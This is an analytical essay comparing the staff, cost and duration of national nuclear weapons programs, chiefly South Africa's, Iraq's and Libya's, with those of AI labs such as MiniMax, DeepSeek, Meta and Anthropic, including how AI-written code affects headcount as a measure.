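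The board had a complete device in 1977 but no enriched uranium for it. It finished a smaller device in 1978 and received the uranium for that one in November 1979. This first working device took an average of 70 people almost nine years, or about 600 person-years. Los Alamos had used about 2,600 person-years by the end of August 1945, but it also had to design the harder plutonium bomb, while South Africa built only gun-type uranium weapons.

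Armscor, the state arms company, then took over and opened a weapons plant called Circle in 1981. Two sources give different headcounts for it. One is David Albright's 1994 account for the Institute for Science and International Security, which draws on interviews with the people who ran the program.

| | Albright | University of Pretoria |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | about 100 | about 70 |
| – directly involved in weapons work | about 40 | |
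| – building the devices | 20 | |
| 1989 | 300 | about 230 |
| – directly involved in weapons work | about half | about half |

Albright's count includes guards and administrators, some of whom the lower figures may leave out. By either count, the plant had about 1% of Armscor's staff, which numbered 26,248 in 1989.

According to the University of Pretoria, an average of 150 people worked at Circle from 1980 to 1989. Adding these nine years to the earlier work gives about 2,000 person-years for the whole program up to its cancellation. About 400 people worked on the program in total, so the average person stayed for about five years, compared with about half a year on the Manhattan Project.

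The program's small, stable staff made its secrets easier to keep, but not entirely safe. Only native-born South Africans could join. Many lost their jobs after the program ended, and 71% of the laid-off employees surveyed by the University of Pretoria were "very dissatisfied". In 1994, sixteen former employees threatened to sell what they knew unless they received better redundancy terms, and Armscor went to court to stop them.

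#### What the program cost

Stumpf (1995), who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation, the board's successor, put the program's total cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years. He converted this to about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate, and this conversion is the source of the figure usually quoted for South Africa.

That conversion understates the program's cost, because the rand had lost most of its value by then. It was worth about $1.28 in 1980 and 38 cents in 1989. If South Africa spent the money evenly over the 1980s, the total was about $480 million at each year's exchange rate. Adjusted for American consumer prices, the estimates range from $0.4 billion using Stumpf's conversion to $1.7 billion using the yearly rates. The true cost is probably below $1.7 billion, since inflation would have pushed more of the spending in rand into the later years.

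Stumpf did not explain what his total covers, but Albright's figures account for part of it. The weapons program's annual budget was about 10 million rand in the early 1980s and 20 million to 25 million at the end. If the budget rose steadily, it added up to about 160 million rand over ten years. A new complex called Advena and improvements to Circle cost another 36 million. The remaining 480 million rand or so, 70% of Stumpf's total, most likely paid for enriched uranium.

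If so, South Africa spent most of its money on fissile material, roughly as the United States had. But the headcounts omit the people who made the material. The University of Pretoria's count excludes staff of the enrichment company and others who contributed indirectly. If enrichment cost as much per worker as weapons work did, 480 million rand would have paid for about 400 people a year. This is only a rough guess, but it suggests that the whole program needed several hundred people at a time rather than several thousand.

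#### Civil spending behind the bomb

Even the figure of 680 million rand excludes much of what made the program possible. South Africa was already a major uranium producer, because its gold mines yielded uranium as a by-product. The United States had supplied a research reactor and its fuel, and South African scientists had trained in America and Europe. Enger describes a program with "little or no foreign assistance" while Albright finds extensive help from abroad, because Enger is referring to the weapons themselves and Albright to the civil nuclear industry they depended on.

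South Africa's pilot enrichment plant made uranium for weapons, fuel for the research reactor, and test fuel for the Koeberg power station near Cape Town. A much larger enrichment plant, built later to supply Koeberg, was a civil project, so its cost does not belong in the bomb program's budget.

#### Why it took so long

Sources disagree on when South Africa's military program began. The chronology in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program* includes an American intelligence report that dates the start to 1973. President F. W. de Klerk said it began in 1974, and Stumpf dates the official change from peaceful to military aims to about 1977. Counting from 1971, South Africa took almost nine years to build a device it could have tested and more than sixteen to build a weapon it trusted.

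South Africa's first device could not be dropped from an aircraft. Armscor completed a second in 1982, but Kelley found that a serious safety defect left the country without a usable weapon until 1988. Albright dates the first fully approved weapon to August 1987. By the end of the program, South Africa had six completed devices, five of which Kelley counts as weapons, and parts of a seventh.

Enrichment also held the program back. At best, the pilot plant could make enough uranium for about one device a year. A chemical reaction inside the plant shut it down in August 1979, and it did not deliver highly enriched uranium again until July 1981. Hiring more weapon designers would have achieved little without more uranium.

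Some of the delay was unrelated to resources. Circle's engineers set very strict standards for safety and reliability, and secrecy forced them to make many parts themselves. Kelley also describes a program that lacked clear direction and made weapons the armed forces hardly wanted. A more hurried government might have finished sooner with the same staff, or hired many more people.

### Pakistan and North Korea

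Pakistan started its program in 1972, could probably assemble a weapon by the mid-1980s and first tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. It has not published accounts that would show the program's total cost. Other countries had already done much of the development work on enrichment. Kelley recounts that the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge technology from the Netherlands in 1974 and bought what Pakistan could not make from a network of mostly European suppliers.

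North Korea began building its own reactor at Yongbyon around 1980 and first tested a nuclear device in October 2006. South Korean officials have put the cost of the nuclear program at between $1 billion and $3 billion, but they have to guess at wages and prices because North Korea publishes neither. Their estimate also includes years of work after the first test.

### The programs side by side

Times in the table run from the decision to start serious work to the first test or weapon. Costs, except North Korea's, are in 2026 dollars, adjusted using consumer prices.

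| Program | Time | Staff | Cost | What the figures include | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 3 years | 125,310 at peak | $35 billion | Contractors' staff, but not outside suppliers or foreign miners | High |
| Soviet Union | 4 years | 330,000 to 460,000 in 1950 | unknown | Mines in Eastern Europe and prison labor | Low |
| Britain | under 6 years | almost 5,000 building Windscale | $4 billion to $6 billion | Cost of all atomic work to 1951, including civil research | Fair for cost; staff at one site only |
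| France | 5 years | unknown | unknown | Civil and military work shared reactors | None for the bomb alone |
| China | 10 years | unknown | about $49 billion | Whole program to the first test | Low in dollars, better in yuan |
| Israel | about 10 years | 2,700 at Dimona in 1986 | about $0.9 billion | Staff long after the first weapon; cost of the reactor only | Low |
| India | about 7 years | up to 75 | under $3 million | Device only, without the plutonium | Fair, but very narrow |
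| South Africa | almost 9 years | 70 on average to 1980; 230 to 300 in 1989 | $0.4 billion to $1.7 billion | Weapons staff only; cost to 1989, probably with enrichment | Good for staff, fair for cost |
| Pakistan | 10 to 15 years | unknown | unknown | | None |
| North Korea | about 26 years | unknown | $1 billion to $3 billion, unadjusted | Includes work after the first test | Low |

No single column ranks the programs reliably. India's figure of 75 people and the Soviet Union's of several hundred thousand differ partly because the Indian figure covers only laboratory staff, while the Soviet one includes miners. South Africa and Britain are the best comparisons for a new program of modest size, because their costs seem to include making the fissile material.

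### Estimates of the smallest possible program

Governments worried about the spread of nuclear weapons have tried to estimate the minimum a program would need. A United Nations expert group reported in 1968 that ten plutonium bombs would cost about $104 million over ten years, or $1 billion in 2026 dollars. A hundred bombs would cost $188 million, because so much of the spending came before the first bomb was built. The group thought a modest program would need about 500 scientists and 1,300 engineers.

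A generation later, the Office of Technology Assessment, the US Congress's research office for science and technology, gave a lower figure for staff. *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993) put the cost of a plutonium program that could make about one weapon a year at $120 million to $300 million in 1992 dollars, of which designing and making the first weapons accounted for only $20 million to $65 million. The total is $290 million to $720 million in 2026 dollars, or about 1% to 2% of the cost of the Manhattan Project.

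The office thought that building the two main plants would take 10 to 20 experienced engineers and several hundred workers for several years. The United Nations' estimate of 1,800 scientists and engineers is far higher, but it covers the technical staff of a continuing program, while the office's 10 to 20 engineers would only direct construction of the plants. A program able to make 10 to 20 weapons a year would be much larger. Its reactor alone would cost $400 million to $1 billion in 1992 dollars and need 50 to 75 engineers and 150 to 200 technicians. Other experts thought practical difficulties could double those figures.

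These estimates assume a government that works openly and makes few mistakes, and the Office of Technology Assessment called its own minimum unrealistically low for that reason. Secrecy, a lack of outside expertise and greater ambitions could together multiply the cost by 10 to 50. The evidence for a multiplier that large came mainly from Iraq, which spent many billions of dollars on several methods at once.

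South Africa's experience suggests that secrecy need not be so expensive if a country doesn't have to hide its enrichment plant. The government announced its plant in 1970, called it commercial, and concealed only what some of the uranium was for. The program cost at most about six times the lowest estimate, and produced six devices instead of one. A country that couldn't present its plant as commercial would have to spend more.

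### Why later programs could be smaller

Countries that started bomb programs after 1945 knew that an atomic bomb would work, which nobody had known in 1942. Later programs could also draw on much of the necessary science, which governments published in the 1950s to encourage nuclear power. In its minimum estimate, the Office of Technology Assessment assumed that development had become cheaper as this knowledge spread.

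However, a country that knew how to build a bomb could still need a large program. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said that this brought the first test forward by two years, from 1951 to 1949. The design saved time in the laboratory, but the Soviet Union still needed uranium, and most of the people in its program worked to mine it.

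Concentrating on one production route made a larger difference. A Manhattan Project that made only plutonium would have cost about $16 billion in 2026 dollars, instead of $35 billion. That saving is more than half of the gap between the Manhattan Project's cost and Britain's $4 billion to $6 billion. Smaller plants, less haste and experience gained in America must account for most of the rest.

South Africa made the same choice in 1969. After working on both routes in the 1960s, it gave up its plutonium reactor, partly because the reactor was taking resources away from enrichment. In 1985 the government limited the program to seven weapons and stopped the remaining plans to produce plutonium for them. According to Albright, an official said that President P. W. Botha feared the cost would otherwise rise sharply.

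A government that wants fewer weapons saves money mainly because it can build a smaller plant. The savings are less than proportional, since ten times as many bombs cost less than twice as much in the United Nations' figures. Such a government also needs fewer people after the first bomb. South Africa could make at most one or two weapons a year, so it did not need an assembly workforce like the one the United States later built up.

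Foreign help reduced the number of workers a country needed at home. France helped Israel, the Soviet Union helped China in the early years, and Canada unintentionally helped India. National headcounts therefore understate the total work involved. Israel's excludes the French engineers who designed and built Dimona, and Pakistan's excludes the Dutch and German engineers who developed the centrifuges that Khan copied.

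Civil nuclear programs also reduced what a country had to spend on the bomb itself. They paid for research reactors, and they trained physicists and chemists and gave them practice in handling radioactive material. They provided a plausible reason for building plants that could serve a weapons program. A finance ministry may reasonably leave these costs out of the bomb's budget because the country would have spent the money anyway, but a government starting without a nuclear industry has to include them.

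A slower pace also kept staff numbers down in any given year, though it doesn't necessarily reduce the total person-years a program needs. The United States compressed its work into about three years because it was at war, while South Africa's team of 70 worked for almost nine.

Because of these savings, a state can build a bomb for less than the Manhattan Project spent. The project is still a good guide to what a rich country spends when it is first, in a hurry and unsure which method will work. The leading AI labs are in a similar position. A company that copies an existing model using published methods is more like Britain or South Africa when they built their bombs.

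### The smallest bomb programs and the smallest AI labs

The smallest AI labs have about as many staff as South Africa's weapons establishment had. MiniMax had 385 people in September 2025, and DeepSeek probably had fewer than 200 when it built V3. These counts exclude the people who make the chips, just as the South African figures exclude the people who enriched the uranium.

| | South Africa's bomb program | MiniMax | DeepSeek |
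|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 70 on average to 1980; 230 to 300 in 1989 | 385 | under 200 |
| Time to first device or leading model | almost 9 years | about 4 years or more | about 1½ years |
| Person-years by then | about 600 | | under 300 |
| Spending per year, 2026 dollars | $45 million to $170 million | about $240 million | |

MiniMax's figure is its rate of spending on research and development in 2025, not adjusted for a year of inflation. By that measure, a small Chinese AI company spends more in a year than South Africa spent on its bomb, even with the conversion that gives South Africa the highest cost. The cost of South Africa's whole program would cover two to seven years of research at MiniMax. Mistral had also raised more money by the end of 2025 than the South African program cost on either conversion.

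The gap is much wider at the top of the industry. Anthropic spent about $126 million a day in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of South Africa's ten-year budget in less than two weeks, and the Office of Technology Assessment's minimum in less than one week.

Bomb programs and AI labs are closer in spending per person than their totals suggest, if the figures include enriched uranium for the bombs and compute for the labs. Circle's own budget was about $80,000 to $320,000 a year per employee in 2026 dollars, and the fall of the rand accounts for much of that range. Stumpf's total, which probably includes the enriched uranium, comes to $300,000 to $1.1 million per person when divided by the average weapons staff of 150. MiniMax spends about $600,000 per employee, including compute, near the middle of that range.

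With similar numbers of people, MiniMax and DeepSeek moved much faster than South Africa's weapons program, in large part because they could buy or rent most of their compute, while South Africa's weapon designers waited years for enriched uranium.

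## Whether staff and money show who can succeed

In the 1980s, Iraq employed thousands of people to build a nuclear bomb but never made enough enriched uranium for one, while South Africa built six with at most about 300 people at its weapons plant. Libya tried for more than thirty years and made less progress than Iraq. Frontier AI has similar mismatches between resources and results. Meta outspent most other developers in 2025 and released a disappointing model, a few months after DeepSeek had come close to the leaders with probably fewer than 200 people.

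### Iraq before 1991

In June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq was acquiring from France. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret, chiefly by the electromagnetic method that the Manhattan Project had used at Y-12. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for banned weapons after the American invasion of 2003, reported in *Nuclear* that the enrichment office had no more than several hundred staff in 1982, but that the program had several thousand by early 1991.

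Other estimates vary widely. The lowest cost, $1 billion for ten years of work, comes from *Botching the Bomb* by the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012). Davis and Kay (1992) drew on their experience as United Nations inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. *Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3)*, a Federation of American Scientists page, is named after the project's cover name. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) cites figures from another political scientist, Dan Reiter.

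| Source | Staff | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| ISG | several hundred in 1982, several thousand in early 1991 | |
| FAS | about 7,000 in 1991, including the atomic energy commission | |
| Davis and Kay | 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers | $5 billion to $10 billion, 1981 to 1991 |
| Reiter, via RealClearWorld | from 400 scientists to 7,000 | from $400 million to $10 billion |
| Hymans | | $1 billion over ten years |

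The figure of 7,000 appears both as the number of scientists and as the total staff. It seems more likely to be the total, because that fits ISG's "several thousand" and because Iraq was short of trained people. The figure of 20,000 workers may include builders and factory staff whom the other counts leave out.

The gap in cost is harder to explain. Davis and Kay tried to value all the equipment and personnel, while Hymans doesn't say what his $1 billion covers. Converted from 1988 prices, the range of $1 billion to $10 billion is about $3 billion to $29 billion in 2026 dollars. The low end exceeds the highest estimate for South Africa, and the high end is not far below the Manhattan Project's cost of $35 billion.

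This effort had produced very little by the Gulf War. According to ISG, Iraq was still bringing its electromagnetic equipment into service and had made micrograms of enriched uranium. A microgram is a billionth of a kilogram, and a simple uranium bomb needs tens of kilograms. The centrifuge team had one machine running on a test stand.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash program to make a single bomb from reactor fuel that it had promised to use only for peaceful purposes. The plan needed a chain of 50 centrifuges, which Iraq didn't have.

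Observers still disagree about how close Iraq was to a bomb. Davis and Kay thought the electromagnetic plant put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one. Hymans thinks a motivated professional team could have used the equipment to produce a bomb within a couple of years, but that Iraq no longer had such a team.

### Libya

Libya began seeking a bomb around 1970 and gave up in December 2003. Its main research centre, at Tajoura, employed 750 Libyan scientists and technicians in 1979, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *Libya Nuclear Facilities*. The fact sheet also says the centre opened in 1983, so either the date or the headcount is doubtful.

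Libya paid the network of the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan at least $100 million, or roughly $200 million in 2026 dollars, according to a White House official cited in Arab News' 2004 report *Libya Paid Qadeer $100m in Nuke Deal*. That figure excludes decades of earlier purchases and salaries, so the estimate by Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif that the program cost about $40 million is almost certainly too low.

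Libya could not use much of what it bought. International inspectors who gained access after 2003 found many of the imports still in packing crates. A uranium conversion plant arrived in prefabricated modules in 1986 and stayed in storage until 1998, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes similar problems in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (War on the Rocks). Staff left some equipment unopened because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would break it. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of the Soviet-built research reactor. Scientists often did not come to work, and the regime could not easily dismiss them because it had so few. It hired Egyptians to fill the gaps, but some went on strike in 1977.

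The only payment for Libya's nuclear program that has an official figure is below the Office of Technology Assessment's minimum for a small plutonium program, although Libya is often cited as a country that spent lavishly and achieved nothing. Its failure is therefore stronger evidence that a shortage of skilled people holds a program back than that money matters little. Iraq is the better test because it had both money and a large technical staff.

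### Hymans's argument about political interference

The success rate of nuclear weapons programs has fallen over time. It should have risen if the spread of knowledge had made bombs easier to build, which would also have made a program's size matter less. Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* lists 17 states that made a dedicated attempt to get the bomb. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, in about 17 years on average, and Iran's case was still open.

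Luck probably doesn't explain the difference. If the ten successes had been spread at random among the 17 projects, the chance of all seven early projects succeeding would have been about 0.6%. The average of 17 years is less reliable because it comes from only three programs, which took 5, 18 and 29 years by Hymans's dates. However, the average is still 15 to 17 years if South Africa's program is counted from 1971, Pakistan's to its first probable capability and North Korea's to its 2006 test.

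Hymans thinks management is the main cause. Nuclear work needs large numbers of scientists and technicians to cooperate and solve problems that nobody above them understands. They do this best when leaders give them enough resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. When leaders rely on fear and greed, people hide bad news and avoid responsibility.

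Leaders can make that mistake more easily in some states than in others. In what Hymans calls a "Weberian legal-rational" state, rules and professional civil servants limit a leader's power to meddle. In a "neo-patrimonial" state, officials depend on the ruler's personal favor, and every technical decision can become political. Most states that sought the bomb after 1970 were closer to the neo-patrimonial type.

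Iraq is his main example of failure. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over the program in the 1980s, set impossible deadlines and made scientists compete by repeating one another's work. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but said one, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and an expensive rotor cracked on its first test run.

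China was much poorer than Iraq, and its ruler, Mao Zedong, was quite willing to interfere. But General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the program, protected his scientists well enough for them to test a bomb in 1964. Hibbs (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a review of the book, concludes from this that a bomb project does best with high priority, gifted managers and politicians who leave it alone.

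This account would explain why a headcount can mislead. Kamel's duplicated teams made Iraq's program larger without bringing it nearer to a bomb, so part of its size came from bad management. But the Manhattan Project also pursued several methods at once, and few people would call it badly run. An outsider who saw only the staff and budget could not have told whether the parallel efforts were a sensible precaution or a waste.

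### Whether interference or neglect did more harm

In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) debated the book with its author. All the reviewers admired the book, but two doubted that it had proved its main point.

Gaurav Kampani, then at Cornell University, objected that Saddam had left his scientists largely alone between 1981 and 1987, and that they had made little progress in that time. He blamed the chief scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who preferred a novel design for the electromagnetic machines to the proven American one and kept his teams from sharing information. Iraq also lacked skilled workers and strong industry. Kampani doubted that the regime ruined every program it ran, since its missile and chemical weapons programs succeeded.

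The dates support Kampani. According to ISG, Kamel took direct charge of the centrifuge work in August 1987 and of the rest of the program only around the end of 1988. He therefore controlled most of it for about two years before Iraq invaded Kuwait, which is too short to explain a decade of slow progress. Hibbs reports that Kamel abruptly dropped the electromagnetic method in favor of centrifuges, but Iraq started building a large electromagnetic plant at Tarmiya in late 1987 and was still installing equipment there in 1991.

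Matthew Fuhrmann of Texas A&M University thought Hymans had dismissed rival explanations too quickly, especially leaders' determination. The United States was fighting a world war when it built the bomb, which must have helped. It also scored lower than Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government quality that Hymans used, yet it finished fastest. The Soviet Union came second, although Fuhrmann classes it as neo-patrimonial.

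Hymans agreed that his index was crude. He replied that institutions make success more or less likely but do not determine it, since a capable manager such as Nie can overcome a bad system. This is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a program in a badly run state succeeds, supporters can credit an unusual manager whom nobody could have identified beforehand.

Braut-Hegghammer argues that scientists in Iraq and Libya mostly worked without interference, and that their rulers had too little control. Dictators such as Saddam and Gaddafi weakened state institutions to protect their own power, which left nobody able to plan a complicated project or check its progress. Neither man understood nuclear science, and their scientists told them only part of what was happening.

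In 1985, Iraq's leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. Two years later, they knew they would miss the deadline and blamed the delay on another agency, which was run by Kamel. Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the weapons program. Kamel threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but never carried out the threat.

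In this version, Kamel's takeover helped because he ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign assistance, and the program began to make some progress. ISG partly supports this account, reporting that German engineers brought European centrifuge designs to Baghdad in August 1988, which sped up slow work. War on the Rocks reports Braut-Hegghammer's conclusion that Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

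Her explanation fits the years before 1987 better than Hymans's, but his fits the cracked rotor and the rushed work that followed. She and Hymans agree that a country can hire thousands of people and still lack an organisation that can notice its own mistakes, and this is the most important point for comparing sizes.

### Attack, sanctions and export controls

Iraq might have succeeded despite its problems if outsiders had not intervened, so its failure can't be blamed wholly on management. The Osirak raid is the most disputed intervention. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that it delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons program, but also forced that program to take a slower and more difficult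 technical route.

If she is right, the raid also made Iraq's program bigger. Enrichment required more people and plants than a reactor that foreign companies would have supplied, and Saddam committed much more money after 1981. A large staff can therefore be a sign that a program has lost access to an easier method.

The Gulf War did more damage. ISG found that the bombing had hit nearly all the key nuclear facilities and largely destroyed both electromagnetic plants, although it missed the main centrifuge sites. Hymans writes that American bombs mostly missed the nuclear sites and that the program had already collapsed from within, but ISG's site-by-site findings are the stronger evidence. Sanctions had already cut off imports for the enrichment work from August 1990, and international inspectors destroyed much of what was left, according to the Arms Control Association.

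Export controls had a weaker effect until the 1990s. Hymans points out that governments tightened and seriously enforced them only then, about twenty years after programs had begun to slow down. A supplier refused to sell Libya a plant that could have prepared uranium for enrichment, but Libya obtained a similar one elsewhere in 1984. Iraq bought centrifuge parts and tools from European firms. Controls pushed both countries towards smugglers and unfamiliar equipment, which probably did the most harm where staff could not repair or adapt it.

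### Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral

Meta had far more money and chips than DeepSeek when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its capital expenditure for that year was about $72 billion, twice the cost of the Manhattan Project, though much of that served its advertising business. Meta advertised that one of the models, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. But Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked 32nd. Meta also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, but had not released it a year later.

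In June 2025 Meta spent a further $14.3 billion on 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its new AI unit. The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one index, ranked it behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Two small labs did about as well that month. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Muse Spark on the same index, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored about the same. Moonshot had about a tenth as many staff as Meta's unit. Mistral was far behind all three. Labs have released newer models since, so these rankings describe only the spring of 2026.

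Meta failed despite its wealth, but it could afford to try again. Few small labs could have replaced their leadership, bought a stake in a supplier and started again within a year. Meta's recovery also fits badly with a simple reading of Hymans, since Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, took a close personal interest and recruited researchers himself. Unlike Iraq's scientists, Meta's could resign and join a rival, and some soon did. Their freedom to leave limits how much damage an overbearing manager can do before he notices.

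Spending and quality were also only loosely connected at Anthropic in 2026. The company spent almost three times as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter as in the first, but Mowshowitz, an industry commentator, thinks it struggled in those months. Users disliked several of its Claude Opus models, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. This is one person's judgment, and compute bought in one quarter may only improve a model released much later.

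#### Too few cases

Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral are too few labs to show whether size and quality are related. Three labs can be ranked in six ways, so their ranking by quality would match their ranking by budget one time in six by chance alone. Adding Moonshot and the three leaders brings the total to seven, but these labs differ in many ways besides size.

Access to chips is the clearest example of a factor that staff size and budget don't measure. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. DeepSeek might have done better with the same staff and unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. But Mistral could buy those chips freely and still fell behind, so access to chips doesn't fully explain which labs succeed either.

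Published methods and differences in talent make the comparison even less clear. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has a design very similar to DeepSeek-V3's, so its quality partly reflects DeepSeek's research.

Small labs that failed also get less attention than those that succeeded. Inflection AI had about 70 staff and had raised roughly $1.5 billion when Microsoft hired most of its employees in March 2024. It had built a good model, but its business could not pay for the next one. Hymans's success rates for bomb programs are meaningful because his list includes failures as well as successes. No comparable list exists for frontier AI, and a list of only the famous small labs would make success look far more likely than it is.

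A large budget does not guarantee a leading model, as Llama 4 shows. A few hundred people can come close to the frontier if they have enough chips, but the evidence cannot show how likely a new team of that size is to succeed.

### What headcount measures when AI does the work

Headcount was a reasonable measure of effort in 1944, because one electrician could do roughly as much as another, but it is a worse one when AI does part of the job. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code. Google said in April that AI generated three-quarters of its new code, up from half the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results.

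A lab where AI writes 80% of the code is less than five times as productive, because engineers also decide what to build, check results and wait for experiments. Suppose an engineer used to spend 40% of the week writing code, and AI now writes 80% of that code. The same work now takes 68% of the time, so output rises by 47%. If AI wrote all the code but did nothing else, output would rise by only 67%. Time spent checking the AI's work reduces these gains, while AI help with other tasks increases them.

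Research has no unit like a line of code, so AI's share of it is harder to measure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it asked 16 of its staff how much the model helped them. The median estimate was that it doubled their output, though none thought it could replace a junior researcher within three months. People judge such gains badly. In an early 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. Anthropic's staff had much better tools than those programmers, and Anthropic has since released several newer models, so AI's contribution has probably grown.

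If AI doubled the output of lab staff, some comparisons between labs and bomb programs would change much more than others. If half to three-quarters of Anthropic's staff do technical work, and AI doubled what they produced from January to September 2026, AI added the equivalent of about 1,400 to 2,100 person-years of work.

| Anthropic, start of 2023 to September 2026 | People only | With AI's contribution in 2026 |
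|---|---|---|
| Person-years | 5,100 to 6,300 | 6,500 to 8,400 |
| Compared with Los Alamos to August 1945 | 2.0 to 2.4 times | 2.5 to 3.2 times |
| Compared with the Manhattan Project's contractors | 2% to 3% | 3% to 4% |

The adjustment makes Anthropic look noticeably larger compared with Los Alamos but hardly changes the comparison with the whole Manhattan Project. To match the project's peak workforce, AI would have to make each of Anthropic's technical staff about 30 to 45 times as productive. No such gain is visible yet, but headcount could quickly stop being a useful measure of what a lab can do. It is also harder to compare headcounts over time, since 200 people at a lab in 2026 can do more than the 200 who built DeepSeek-V3.

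Counting AI agents as staff would not make staff size a reliable sign of who can succeed. A lab can run one copy of a model all year or thousands of copies for an hour, and the copies share strengths and blind spots. How much useful work they do depends on the model, the task and how well people check the results.

So far, AI has not made the leading labs smaller. Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept hiring quickly, possibly because faster work gives a lab more projects to pursue and more output to check.

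Anthropic expects AI to take over much more of its research. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan to have its models build better models, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot do this. Instead of appearing on the payroll, the cost of that work would appear in the compute bill, where it is hard to separate from the cost of training or serving customers.

Budgets would then become a better guide to a lab's capacity than headcounts, although they would still not show how well the lab used the money. The change could be hardest on small labs with few chips. Until now, a lab such as DeepSeek could partly make up for scarce compute with clever engineers. That will be harder if its rivals increasingly use AI systems as engineers, because a lab with few chips can run fewer of them.
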